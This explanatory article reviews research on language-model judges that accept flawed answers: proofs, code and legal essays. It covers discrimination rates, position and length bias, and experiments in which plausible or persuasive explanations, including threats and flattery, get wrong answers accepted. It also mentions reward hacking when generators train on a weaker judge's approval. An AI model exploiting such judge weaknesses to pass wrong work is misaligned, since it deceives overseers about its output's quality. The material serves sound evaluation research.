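# When Persuasive but Incorrect Reasoning Beats Correct Answers Before Weaker Judges

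## What does it mean for a wrong answer to beat a correct one before a judge?

AI developers now routinely use one language model to grade another's answers. Like the human grader it replaces, the grading model often has no answer key and must judge from the question and answer alone. It sometimes accepts a wrong answer because the reasoning reads well, and sometimes picks a wrong answer over a correct one shown alongside it.

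*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a public collection of school-arithmetic word problems. Randy has drawn 5 pictures, Peter 3 more than Randy, and Quincy 20 more than Peter, and the question is how many there are in total. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but it added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A second model, with 7 billion parameters, read the problem and the solution and had to answer Yes or No to whether the final answer was correct. It leaned clearly towards Yes, with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

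A 7-billion-parameter model can probably add three small numbers, but this one had to reply in a single word, with no room to work through the sum itself, and everything it read before the last number was right. Wang picked the case by hand from the middle of an experiment that trained the smaller model on the larger one's approval, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Its mistake, an arithmetic slip, is also not the most common kind. Wang had a language model sort 220 supposedly wrong answers that various judges had accepted. The first error was a flawed plan (a missing step or the wrong operation) in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28.

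The model that produces the answer is the *generator*, and the person or model that accepts, scores or chooses between answers is the *judge*. The *gold label* is an independent record of whether an answer is correct. Researchers need it to tell when a judge is wrong, which is why much of the work uses mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Even gold labels contain errors. Wang's gold labels came from a program that looked for the final number in each solution, and in a sample of 300 accepted answers that the program had marked wrong, 17 were right. One of these correctly concluded that Bob could shuck 240 oysters "in 2 hours", but the program took the 2 as the final answer.

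A judge's verdict has three main uses. It can grade a single answer, as when a developer reports what share of a model's answers pass. It can choose among several answers to the same question, and only the winner reaches the user. It can also serve as the reward in training, where each approval makes the generator more likely to write that kind of answer again. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that mistaken approval matters most in training, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the generator that flawed reasoning is good enough, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

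The judge can also be asked in two ways. In *pointwise scoring* it sees each answer alone and returns a yes, a no or a mark, so a wrong answer beats a correct one by getting a higher mark, or by being accepted when the correct one is rejected. In *pairwise comparison* it sees both answers together and says which is better, so the wrong answer wins if the judge picks it. A judge can pick a winner in pairwise comparison even when its pointwise marks barely separate the two answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good, closely matched answers in both ways, fifty times each. The average marks within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge's marks favoured one side by a statistically detectable amount. Both judges still named winners when asked which answer was better.

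### Measuring a judge

Two rates describe a judge that accepts or rejects answers. The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls the first minus the second the judge's *discrimination*. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones has a discrimination of zero, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness.

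In an invented example, a generator writes 100 answers, of which 60 are correct. The judge accepts 57 of the correct answers (95%) and 18 of the 40 wrong ones (45%), or 75 in all. Treating the acceptance rate as accuracy would give the generator a score of 75%, when its true accuracy is 60%. That 15-point difference is the *judge–truth gap*. Of the 75 accepted answers, 18 (24%) are wrong. The judge's discrimination is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50.

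The general formula, for a generator with a share *a* of correct answers, is

acceptance rate = false-positive rate + discrimination × *a*

which here gives 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.75. It is useful in practice because a developer can estimate both rates on a small set of answers with gold labels and then interpret the judge's verdicts on a much larger set without them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this, using a formula of the same form to translate a limit on a model's true failure rate into a limit on the rate that the judge reports.

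The 24% depends on the generator as well as the judge. If the same judge evaluates a generator that gets only 20 of 100 answers right, it accepts 19 correct answers and 36 wrong ones, so 65% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Studies that report only how often the judge was right are therefore hard to compare. In the original example, the judge gives the right verdict on 79 of 100 answers, but accepting every answer would give the right verdict on 60.

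The same two rates also give the odds of a wrong answer beating a correct one. If the judge sees one of each separately and its two verdicts are independent, it accepts the wrong answer and rejects the correct one only about 2% of the time (0.45 × 0.05). It accepts both about 43% of the time and rejects both about 3% of the time. If a coin toss settles those ties, the wrong answer wins one time in four, and most of those wins come from ties. In general, its chance of winning is (1 − discrimination) / 2, which rises to one half when discrimination is zero.

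Making a judge stricter usually lowers both its false-positive rate and its true-positive rate. There seems to be room for stricter judging, since roughly 60–65% of all mistakes by the best three judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, were acceptances of wrong answers. But *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models on a judge's verdicts at different thresholds and found that strictness also had a drawback. At the default threshold, the trained models gave 7 to 19 rewarded wrong answers per 100 training questions. At a much stricter threshold, they gave about one, but they now held back 20 to 44 answers that they knew per 100 new questions. Withholding rewards from good answers is therefore more harmful than Elasky and colleagues' contrast might suggest, and a low false-positive rate is hard to interpret without the true-positive rate.

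### Random error, presentation bias and convincing error

A gold label can show that the judge accepted or preferred a wrong answer, but not why. There are at least three quite different possible reasons.

One is noise. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same judge can return different verdicts on the same material. Repeating an identical trial many times can isolate this effect. In Yagubyan's fifty repetitions, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and for 28% of questions more than a fifth did. The order of the two answers also varied at random between repetitions, so some of those flips may reflect order rather than noise. Noise favours neither answer, so a wrong answer that won by luck should lose the majority of repeated trials, provided that the judge favours the correct answer on average.

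A judge may also favor an answer for its presentation, whatever its content. The usual test for position bias is to show the judge the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran this test on 1,120 pairs and found that the two verdicts were inconsistent in 25% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76% for Llama3-8B. These figures include both noise and real preference for a position. *BayesJudge* (2026) separates the two by checking which position the inconsistent verdicts favor. On a set of text summaries, Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts. In 794 of them it chose the second answer both times, and in only one did it choose the first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 such verdicts, spread much more evenly.

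Another control is to show a judge two copies of the same answer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with five models from 2024 and 2025 and found almost no preference for either slot. This test may understate the bias, because a tie is very easy to spot when the texts are identical. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges declared a tie every time on identical plain answers, and the order began to matter only once one of the answers carried what looked like citations. A judge can therefore pass the identical-copies test and still favour a slot when the answers differ. Judging answers one at a time does not remove the problem altogether either, since *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favoured certain places in the list of possible scores.

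Tests of length and style compare answers that have the same content but differ in presentation. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length and scored each judge from −1 (always prefers the shorter) to +1 (always prefers the longer). Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Formatting mattered more than length for most of the judges. Four of the five strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content.

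None of this involves a wrong answer yet. To learn whether a preference for length makes wrong answers win, one has to compare cases where the correct answer is longer with cases where it is shorter. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the difference in the judge's accuracy between those two cases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports similar accuracy figures on GSM8K problems for reward models, which are models trained to score answers. DeBERTa, an older model, picked the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was wordy and 50% of the time when it was concise. A Llama-based model from AllenAI showed the opposite pattern, with 56% for wordy and 81% for concise. So one can't safely assume that judges favour long answers, and the length that helps a wrong answer win before one judge may make it lose before another.

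Finally, the judge may accept the error because the reasoning offered for it looks sound, as seems to happen in the picture-counting example. Testing this requires holding the answer fixed and varying only the reasoning. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 models that read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, sometimes with an explanation. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when the answer stood alone, 29.7% when it came with a short justification, and 28.6% when it came with step-by-step reasoning.

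Two controls strengthen the result. Replacing the explanation with generic filler moved the judges slightly towards rejection, and replacing it with reasoning from a different question moved all 14 towards rejection, by much more on average. Extra text alone therefore can't explain the effect, which seems to require text that supports the particular answer.

Short justifications also helped correct answers. They raised the average true-positive rate from about 77% to 87% and the false-positive rate from about 58% to 70%, so discrimination, the gap between the two, hardly changed (19 points before, 17 after). The judges became more willing to accept any answer that came with a plausible explanation, but they didn't become clearly worse at telling right from wrong. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

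If explanations make correct and wrong answers more persuasive by about the same amount, a wrong answer should gain most when the correct one has less support. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tests judges on this situation by pairing a bare correct answer with a long, well-structured but incorrect chain of reasoning. Such a pair is hard to judge, but a judge's failure doesn't show whether length or apparent soundness misled it, since both favour the wrong answer.

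Order can't be the cause in the example of the 31 pictures, because the judge saw no rival answer. Wang computed the score directly from how strongly the judge favoured Yes over No, with no random draw, so a rerun should give practically the same figure. Length also looks unlikely, because in that part of the experiment the wrong answers that judges accepted were shorter on average than those they rejected. Convincing error is therefore the best explanation, though the only way to settle it would be to show the same judge the answer "31" without its working.

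### Why use a judge that is weaker than the generator?

Careful human experts are an alternative to weaker judges, but there are not enough of them. Elasky and colleagues note that human labels are expensive and that developers typically collect them in advance, so the labels lag behind the model as it changes during training. Some work needs even rarer expertise. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Reviewers are also scarce in everyday software work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) brings together studies which found that many code changes written by AI get no review at all, and that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

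The other reason is that a developer training a new model can only use judges that already exist. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe using a previous-generation model to judge the next one as a natural way to develop models, and they built their experiment at Google DeepMind to resemble it. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the competition-style mathematics problems. The generator began slightly below that level and soon passed it, while the judge did not change. They expect that people, too, will eventually be unable to evaluate what a more capable system produces.

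A weaker judge may do well enough when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Zhou worries that, for most reasoning tasks, judging whether an answer looks right is easier still, and that a judge without a reference answer does this instead of checking.

"Weaker" should mean that the judge solves the task less well than the generator, and the gap varies a great deal between experiments. Elasky and colleagues measured it for each of their pairs. In one, on programming problems, the generator solved 74% and the judge 65%. In another, on abstract visual puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5%. Model size is at best a rough substitute for this measurement. One of Wang's judges had about two fifths of its generator's parameters but solved almost as many problems, 58.5% against 61%. The judge that accepted 31 pictures was nearly five times the size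 of its generator, so a larger model can accept a wrong answer from a smaller one.

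## How often do judges accept flawed mathematics, code and argument?

Researchers measure how often judges accept flawed answers by collecting a fixed set of answers, establishing which are correct, and asking a judge about each. Nobody has trained or selected these answers to please the judge, so the error rates are a baseline for cases where someone has. The most detailed rates come from mathematical proofs, which experts can check line by line.

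### University-level proofs

A proof is harder to judge than the picture-counting problem, because there is often no final number to check and one bad step can invalidate the whole argument. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 272 problems from ten fields of advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. Five models wrote proofs: OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allowed an unexplained detail but not a logical error, and 67.7% passed.

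Seven models graded the same proofs using a marking guide (a *rubric*) that experts had refined for each problem. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6%, and GPT-5.2 Pro, whose grades matched the experts' best across most fields, passed 38.0%.

Much of this doesn't show in the overall pass rates. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all the proofs and the experts passed 67.7%, a judge–truth gap of 4.5 points, the smallest of any judge. But DeepSeek-V3 accepted about 40% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones. These errors nearly cancelled out in the total because there were twice as many sound proofs as flawed ones. A developer who compared only the totals would have picked DeepSeek-V3 as the most accurate judge.

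Gonzalez and colleagues also ran all seven judges with a stricter rubric that penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The experts' marks stayed the same, so in this run the judges had more reason than the experts to reject a proof.

| Judge (stricter rubric) | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs accepted | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 89.0% | 54.6 |
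| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 92.3% | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 92.1% | 50.6 |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 89.9% | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 83.9% | 48.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 93.7% | 34.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 96.6% | 24.5 |

Five of the seven judges are within six points of one another on discrimination, the ability to tell correct proofs from flawed ones. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick were worse at it. DeepSeek-V3 accepted fewer flawed proofs than Claude Opus 4.5 mainly because it was stricter with all proofs, correct ones included. The stricter rubric did little to change discrimination. It cut DeepSeek-V3's false-positive rate by 4.5 points, but it also cut the true-positive rate by 3.8.

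Gemini 3.0 Pro was both a generator and a judge. The experts passed 86.4% of its proofs, the highest rate of the five generators, but as a judge it accepted about two in five flawed proofs. These overall rates are not enough to show that a model can prove a theorem and still miss errors in someone else's proof of it, because flawed proofs cluster on hard problems, including some that Gemini also failed.

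A proof that scores 0.75 fails, but that score can mean a single contained error in an otherwise sound argument. One expert gave 0.75 to an algebra proof with two unjustified steps, and in the same comment complained about its childish writing and stray capital letters. Some of the judges' false positives are therefore probably disagreements about how much a small gap matters. The average scores support this more for GPT-5.2 Pro, which gave 0.830 against the experts' 0.795, than for Llama 4 Maverick, which gave 0.901. The coarse scale doesn't seem to explain the judges' leniency, since they showed the same leniency when they only had to answer pass or fail.

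The errors also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs an average of 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored them about 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges give high scores to combinatorial arguments that look rigorous and mark down analysis proofs for omitting standard steps that an analyst would leave out. That may be right, but part of the pattern would appear even if a judge were equally lenient in every field. The experts passed only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's combinatorics proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's, so there were many flawed proofs to over-score. Most complex analysis proofs were good, which left more room to score them too low than too high.

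### Proofs of false statements

A few of the problems required a proof of a false statement. One submission to such a problem, in abstract algebra, relied on the claim that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, a type of ring in which every ideal consists of the multiples of a single element. The claim is false because the polynomials in *x* and *y* with no constant term form an ideal, but none of them divides both *x* and *y*. Gonzalez and colleagues report that experts scored such submissions 0.0 out of 1.0, while nearly every frontier judge gave them 0.9. GPT-5.2 Pro rated the algebra argument "mathematically sound and well-structured".

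Judges could also penalise a correct answer for contradicting the question. Another problem was to prove that two conditions were together equivalent to a network having a unique minimum spanning tree (the cheapest set of links that connects every point). One direction of the equivalence is false. When a generator said so and gave a valid counterexample, DeepSeek-V3 judged the mathematics accurate but scored the answer 0.75, below the pass mark, because it hadn't proved the statement as given. Gemini 3.0 Pro also deducted marks for this, but gave the answer 0.9 and described it as better than the question.

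The prompt may have contributed, since it told judges to grade exclusively on the rubric, which gave them little encouragement to question the problem. These are also chosen examples, so they can't show how often judges accept a proof of a false statement.

Other examples suggest that judges sometimes find an error and then don't act on it. Gemini 3.0 Pro recognised that one proof constructed a geometric object that a known theorem rules out, but still gave the proof 0.5. GPT-5.2 Pro gave 0.25 or 0.5 to submissions that contained only the restated problem and a software error message. These scores aren't passes, so they don't add to the false-positive rates above, but they would raise a generator's average mark. Gonzalez and colleagues often found that judges' written critiques listed substantial errors beside a passing or overly generous score.

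Models also miss errors in proofs they write themselves. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) used a simple logical notation that a program can check, so its gold labels didn't depend on a grader's opinion. Models often wrote proofs containing invalid steps that they rejected when they saw them in isolation. A model's ability to recognise an isolated error is therefore weak evidence that it will catch the same error in the middle of a long argument.

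### Olympiad proofs: better judges and harder tests

The best counter-evidence comes from competition mathematics. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 proofs for 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as a pass. Each judge saw a correct reference proof and general grading instructions, but not the problem's marking scheme.

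Two cheap judges, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with the human grader's pass or fail verdict on 87.5% and 86.0% of 200 sampled proofs. Two expensive judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed on 85.5% and 84.0%. The sample is too small to rank these four, but it supports Grayzel's narrower claim that the two cheap judges were at most five points worse than the expensive ones. A third cheap model, Gemma-4-31B, agreed on only 79.5%. Grading the sample cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

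One can also calculate from the published scores how many flawed proofs each judge passed. Of the 143 proofs in the sample that humans had failed, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 25 (17%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, passed 26 (18%). GPT-OSS-120B passed 20 (14%), DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 16 (11%) and Gemma-4-31B passed 36 (25%). All five rates are well below the 38% for GPT-5.2 Pro on university proofs.

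Grayzel then ran the three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs, 659 of which humans had failed. Gemma-4-31B passed 183 of the failed proofs. Requiring all three judges to agree before passing a proof cut that number to 45 but rejected more good proofs. Not all 45 are clear mistakes. Humans had given 32 of them a 4 or a 5, but the instructions allowed the judges only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a judge had to give a mostly correct proof either a 1 or a pass. When GPT-5.5 re-marked 25 of the 45 without seeing the earlier marks, it agreed with the judges on 10 and with the humans on 15.

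The reference proof probably explains part of the good result, because a judge with a correct proof can notice that a key step is missing without having to solve the problem. Grayzel compares this result with an earlier study by Naik and colleagues, in which judges had no reference and the cheap ones were about 10% less accurate than frontier models.

A reference helped less in a harder test from October 2026. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and picked a target mark for each solution. They then deliberately added errors that should lower the solution to that mark under a marking scheme from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. Two experts independently marked the 48 resulting solutions.

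Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between graders, weighting each disagreement by the square of its size. It is 1 when two graders give identical marks and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The two experts reached 0.76. None of the 14 models in this comparison reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and the full marking scheme. Without either, the best model reached 0.53.

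Most of the judges for which Ospanov and colleagues give detailed results marked too generously. With the reference and marking scheme, and a single attempt at each solution, Kimi-K2.5 over-marked by an average of 2.24 points out of 7, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.73 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview by 1.35, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash under-marked by 0.69. The same model can also err in either direction. On a set of solutions that another model had damaged, Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode off over-marked by 1.54 points with the reference and marking scheme, and under-marked by 3.40 without either.

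The two studies agree more than they first appear to, although these results look more pessimistic than Grayzel's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was tested in both and did relatively well each time. It was also similarly strict, marking 0.79 points below the humans on average in Grayzel's samples. The studies also use different measures. A judge that gives 1 to a proof worth 4 agrees with the human that the proof fails, but the difference in scores lowers its kappa.

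The kind of error may also matter. A damaged copy of a correct solution still follows the right plan and contains most of the right steps, so comparing it with the reference shows few obvious differences. A failed proof that a model wrote from scratch may have errors that are easier to see. With only 48 solutions to six problems, it is hard to know how much of the gap this explains.

### Research-level proofs

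Research mathematics usually has no reference proof. The ten research-level problems in *First Proof*, which OpenAI attempted, came from mathematicians' unpublished work, and the mathematicians graded the answers to their own questions. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) reviews these experts' reports on why earlier models failed. The models had produced long, well-typeset, formally structured proofs that were wrong in substance, and their output rarely indicated that they had failed to find a proof.

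In one question, the mathematician Martin Hairer asks whether a probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that the two agree on which events have probability zero. The correct answer is no. A model answered yes, arguing that the measure is equivalent to a simpler and better understood one, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". That claim is false in three dimensions, and its failure is what the question is about. The rest of the argument followed correctly from it, so a judge who didn't know the field could catch the error only by doubting a sentence that reads like background knowledge.

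Other failures were just as hard to spot by reading the proof. In one, the model replaced the objects in the question with related, better-known ones without saying so, and solved that problem instead. In another, it showed correctly that a surface could be smoothed near each of its corners, but never checked that the local smoothings fitted together. Some proofs cited lemmas that don't exist, but a reader can catch this by trying to look them up.

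Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the questions. All eight were incorrect, and each relied on at least one important claim without justification. They built a detector that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and passed the matching sentences to a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Every claim the judge flagged was a real problem, but the detector found one in only four proofs. In the other four, the unjustified step appeared without any of these phrases, so the judge never saw it. Eight proofs from one mid-range model are far too few to estimate a rate, and the study didn't measure how often a judge would accept a whole proof of this kind.

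*LemmaBench* (2026) comes closer to doing so. It takes lemmas from research mathematics and has models prove them and other models judge the proofs. Human experts checked proofs that the model judges had accepted and agreed with 67–83% of the verdicts, depending on the models involved. The experts therefore considered between one in six and one in three of these proofs wrong.

### Programs that a judge reads but doesn't run

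Code is easier to check than a proof because anyone can run it. A judge that only reads a program has to work out what the program would do. To catch an error, the judge must think of an input that triggers it and then trace the steps correctly.

Suppose a program is meant to return the median of a list of numbers, and it does so by sorting the list and returning the item halfway along. For the list 7, 1, 3 it correctly returns 3. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it also returns 3, but the median is 2.5, because a list of even length has two middle items and the program should average them. Sorting the list and looking in the middle are both correct steps, and a judge that tests the program mentally on three numbers will find that it works, though running it on 1, 2, 3, 4 would expose the mistake.

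The program could also include a comment saying that it handles lists of both odd and even length. The computer ignores comments, so the program would still return 3. But a careful judge should check the code for both cases, and a judge that trusts the comment may not. A claim in the surrounding text that the solution has passed all tests could have the same effect. The false comment resembles the false "fundamental result" in the research proof, except that checking it takes seconds and no special expertise.

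Showing the judge two programs may help in a case like this. If the second program averages the two middle items, the difference draws the judge's attention to lists of even length. The comparison gives no such hint when both programs overlook the same case or differ in many harmless ways. Reading code is also a poor way to catch programs that give right answers too slowly or fail only with a particular version of other software.

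Running a program gives a better gold label than reading it, but the label can still be wrong. In studies of code, "correct" usually means that the program passed a particular set of tests. If all the tests use lists of odd length, the faulty median program counts as correct, and a judge that rejects it for the right reason counts as wrong.

### Legal argument

Legal writing can't be checked by running a program or verifying a proof, so the gold label is normally a human grade, which is much less certain than a label in mathematics. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes an experiment in which 15 or 16 people each marked the same 15 scripts from a German practice exam. They had a model solution but no points scheme. On a scale of 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by 6.47 points on average.

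The range across 15 people exaggerates how much two of them typically disagree. If the marks had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, two randomly chosen graders would typically differ by about two points. That difference still matters when a study compares a model with a single human. If the model marks an essay two points higher than the grader does, the essay's rhetoric may have inflated the mark, or the two may only be disagreeing as two humans would. In a 1968 American study in which 17 law professors graded the same essays, a single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. An average over many graders is therefore a much better standard for catching a judge's errors.

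However, averaging won't remove a bias the graders share. Nagl notes that human marks for legal answers rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. If the people who set the gold label respond to presentation, a model judge that also responds to it can look accurate.

Legal questions can also have more than one acceptable answer. German examination law forbids examiners to mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even when it departs from the model solution. A judge that rejects everything that differs from the model solution could therefore look reliable while rejecting sound but unusual arguments. Nagl found no tests of automatic graders on alternative solutions of this kind, so the true-positive rate is as uncertain as the false-positive rate.

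The survey finds that a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to bring model judges closer to human graders. But in one study with attorneys, comparing answers in pairs recovered the order of three quality levels better than rubric scores did. Nagl also concludes that no rubric-based judge is yet robust to manipulation, and that studies rarely report how well their human graders agreed with each other. Without that figure, one can't tell how much of a model's apparent error comes from disagreement among the graders.

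### Comparing the rates

The safest comparisons are between judges that graded the same answers under the same conditions. Llama 4 Maverick is clearly a worse judge of university proofs than GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of flawed university proofs and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of flawed olympiad proofs, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.2 Pro is the worse judge, because the two rates come from different sets of proofs.

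Changing only the material can produce a difference that large. Grayzel repeated the experiment with the same three judges and prompt on ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs for competition problems. The rates below are calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | Flawed proofs accepted, IMO-GradingBench | Flawed proofs accepted, ProofBench | Sound proofs accepted, IMO-GradingBench | Sound proofs accepted, ProofBench |
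|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 8% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 11% | 89% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 5% | 81% | 61% |

Gemma-4-31B went from weakest to strongest of the three judges in overall agreement with the human graders, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from first to last. All three accepted fewer flawed proofs on ProofBench, so the difference comes at least partly from the proofs or from how the experts marked them. A false-positive rate depends on both the judge and the set of answers, so it is risky to assume that it holds for a new set without checking.

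Studies also report accepted flawed proofs as shares of different totals. LemmaBench's figure of 17–33% is the share of accepted proofs that were flawed. This differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of flawed proofs that judges accepted, and the two measures can rank judges in opposite orders. On IMO-GradingBench's olympiad proofs, Gemma-4-31B accepted 28% of flawed proofs, and 36% of all the proofs it accepted were flawed. On university proofs, Llama 4 Maverick accepted 75% of flawed proofs, but only about 27% of all the proofs it accepted were flawed. Llama did better on LemmaBench's measure because two thirds of the university proofs were sound, compared with one third of the olympiad proofs. The average over-marking in Ospanov and colleagues' study can't be converted into either measure without the individual marks.

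The judges also had different kinds of help. They had a rubric for each problem on the university proofs, a reference proof on IMO-GradingBench, and neither in part of Ospanov and colleagues' study. Only the last condition resembles judging a new problem without a reference, and in that condition the judges agreed least with experts.

These rates also don't isolate the effect of a judge being weaker than the generator. Grayzel measured how well models judge proofs but not how well they solve the problems, and the other studies of proof judging also mostly compare models as graders. Isolating the effect would require measuring each judge's success rate at solving the problems, then its false-positive rate separately on those it can and can't solve.

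## What makes a wrong answer convincing to a model judge?

A flawed proof contains reasons for its conclusion, often stated in a confident tone. Either the reasons or the tone could persuade a judge, but experiments so far point mostly to the reasons.

### Ordinary explanations against deliberate persuasion

Cai and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They gave 14 image-reading judges short justifications, step-by-step reasoning and arguments written to persuade. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models, and got 96 wrong. It also wrote the explanations, each 80 to 100 words long. For the persuasive arguments, it rewrote its step-by-step reasoning with each of 41 techniques, such as compliments, time pressure, expert endorsement and threats.

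On average, persuasive arguments were no better than other explanations at reducing the judges' rejection of wrong answers. They cut rejections by 12.5 points, compared with 12.7 for a plain justification and 13.8 for step-by-step reasoning. Three models rated how much persuasive language each technique produced, and the ratings did not correlate with the technique's effect. Threats got the highest rating and cut rejections by 15.2 points, while packing in information got the lowest and cut them by 14.4.

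The persuasive arguments were fairly mild, though. On a scale from 1 (neutral description) to 5 (dominated by rhetoric), the average scores for the techniques ranged from about 1.8 to 3.0, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary explanations. GPT-5.4 mini also had to keep the original evidence and invent no visual details. The experiment is good evidence that rhetoric adds little to an explanation that already includes reasons, but it doesn't test rhetoric without reasons or arguments based on freely invented evidence.

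Explanations could also overturn confident verdicts. Judges had to choose between "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" and "definitely correct". Of the wrong answers that a judge had called definitely incorrect, it accepted 36–39% when they came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when they came with the content-free control.

That control was the generic filler, a paragraph that mentioned "key visual elements" and "contextual clues" without identifying them. With the other control, reasoning taken from a different question, judges rejected 74.5% of the wrong answers but also 54.0% of the correct ones. Real explanations typically named and endorsed the answer, but the filler never named it, so some of the effect might come from repeating the answer. An explanation that only restated the answer would test this.

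### More lenient, or less able to tell right from wrong?

An explanation can raise the false-positive rate by making a judge more lenient towards all answers, or by making it worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It assumes that the judge implicitly rates how correct each answer seems and accepts any answer rated above a threshold. Correct answers get higher ratings on average, but some wrong answers are rated above some correct ones.

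The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"). A higher *d′* means that the judge can tell the groups apart more easily. The position of the threshold is the *criterion*, *c*, and a lower *c* means a more lenient judge. If *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve, then

*d′* = *z*(true-positive rate) − *z*(false-positive rate)

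*c* = −½ × [*z*(true-positive rate) + *z*(false-positive rate)]

A hypothetical judge illustrates the difference. Without explanations, it accepts 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. The other two rows show how explanations might change those rates.

| Invented judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
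| Explanations make it more lenient | 93% | 69% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Explanations make it unable to tell | 69% | 69% | 0 | −0.5 |

The false-positive rate rises from 50% to 69% in both cases, so researchers who test only wrong answers can't tell which change occurred. The difference matters because a developer could correct the lenient judge by raising its threshold for accepting an answer, but no threshold would help a judge with a *d′* of zero. *d′* is also useful alongside discrimination, which drops from 34 points to 24 for the lenient judge even though that judge can still separate the groups as well as before.

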